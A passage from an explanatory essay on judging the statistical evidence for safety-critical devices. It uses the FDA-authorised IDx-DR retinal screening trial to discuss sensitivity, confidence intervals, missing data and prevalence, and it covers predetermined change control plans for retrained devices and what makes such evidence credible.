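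In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a device that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Its trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care practices, and 819 of them had complete results. Specialists at a separate reading centre decided who had the disease, using better images than the device received.

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Device found disease | 173 | 65 |
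| Device found no disease | 25 | 556 |

The sensitivity was 173/198, or 87.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 82% to 92%. The specificity was 556/621, or 89.5%. The sensitivity estimate exceeded the trial's goal of 85%, but its interval extends below 85%, so the trial did not show at 95% confidence that the true sensitivity is above the goal. Readers can check this because the counts are public.

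The counts also show how much the 81 people missing from the analysis could have affected the result. If the disease was as common among them as among the others, about 20 had it. Even on the pessimistic assumption that the device would have missed all 20, its sensitivity would drop to 79%. Leaving these people out therefore could not have made a very bad device look good unless the disease was much more common among them.

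In its 2007 statistical guidance for diagnostic tests, the FDA asks companies to report fractions such as 490/500 as well as percentages. It also warns against improving results by rechecking only the apparent errors. Suppose the makers of a device with these results asked experts to recheck only the 25 misses, and the experts decided that ten of those people were healthy after all. The sensitivity would rise to 173/188, or 92%. But some of the 173 successes may also have had the wrong label, and nobody would have rechecked them. The shuttle's engineers would make the same mistake if they reviewed only the encounters in which the detector appeared to miss someone.

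How far a doctor should trust a result depends on how common the disease is, as well as on the device's sensitivity and specificity. In the trial, 24% of people had the disease, and 73% of the positive results were correct. In a group where only 5% have it, 30% of the same device's positive results would be correct. Disease frequency plays the same role here as the operational profile does for the shuttle.

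### Why the statistics are easier in medicine

IDx-DR missed 12.6% of the people with the disease, over 1,000 times the shuttle's limit of 10^-4. Measuring an error rate this large takes a few hundred patients, while checking the shuttle's limit takes tens of thousands of demands. Doctors miss cases too, so a device with a substantial error rate can still improve care, especially for people who would otherwise not be examined. Diabetic eye disease usually develops slowly, so a later screening may find what the first one missed.

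The data are also easier to interpret. The observations are mostly independent if the analysis counts patients instead of images, and specialists or later tests can often establish who was ill.

Clinicians check the output of many devices before acting on it, but IDx-DR gives its result without a specialist's interpretation. For a device that assists a doctor, the relevant error rate is that of the doctor and device together. Researchers measure it by having several doctors read the same cases with and without the device. If 15 doctors each read 200 cases, the study has 3,000 readings in each condition but only 200 patients and 15 doctors, so the analysis has to allow for the fact that some cases are harder and some doctors are less accurate. Such a study can also show whether doctors accept the device's errors too readily. Assuming without a test that doctors will catch those errors has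 the same weakness as applying the scanner's success rate on all pedestrians to the ones the detector missed.

### Approving changes in advance

Retraining creates the same problem for a diagnostic device as for the shuttle, since the old test results don't directly apply to the new version. The FDA's solution is a predetermined change control plan, and Congress gave it explicit authority to use these plans in 2022. The company submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews them together. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, the plan has three parts.

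1. A description of the specific changes the company intends to make, such as retraining the device for a new camera.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass criteria, and how users will receive the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how several changes might affect each other.

The company can then make the planned changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol and the results meet the criteria. A change outside the plan may need a fresh review.

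Suppose a plan requires each new version's sensitivity to be above 80% with 95% confidence, using a two-sided interval. If the test uses 300 new patients who have the disease, the version passes if it misses no more than about 46 of them. The company could repeat such a test every year. The shuttle's engineers could write the same kind of plan, but each new version would still need its own three-year test. Approving the test in advance reduces paperwork but not the amount of testing, so the approach works best where the permitted error rate is fairly high.

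The plan also has to limit repeated tests on the same patients, for the same reason that the shuttle's test set stays sealed. Small declines can also add up. If each version may be two percentage points less sensitive than the one before, five updates could lower sensitivity by ten points even though each one passes. A fixed minimum, or a comparison with the version the FDA originally reviewed, prevents this.

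### Conditions for credible evidence

The three fields differ mainly in how rare failures have to be, but in all of them a statistical claim depends on similar safeguards, including a source of correct answers independent of the product. Sizewell B's engineers could calculate when the reactor should shut down, and the eye specialists had better images than the device. Tesla's counts of hard braking and honking lack such a check until somebody shows how they relate to crashes.

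The pass criterion and the population also have to be fixed before the results are known. The risk that they will be adjusted afterwards is greatest under the UN rules, because the manufacturer proposes its own interpretation of a careful driver. An approval authority can reduce this risk by agreeing on the reference driver, the routes and the number of permitted failures before the main test.

Someone without a stake in the result must then be able to examine it. This doesn't always require full publication: much of a nuclear safety case is confidential, but an independent team and a regulator with technical staff can study it in detail. Where the public also has to trust the decision, the authority can publish a summary, as the FDA does for many devices. For a driving system, a useful summary would give the software version, the distance driven under each set of conditions, who drove, the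 numbers of crashes and interventions, and the confidence intervals. It would also state which software changes require a new test.
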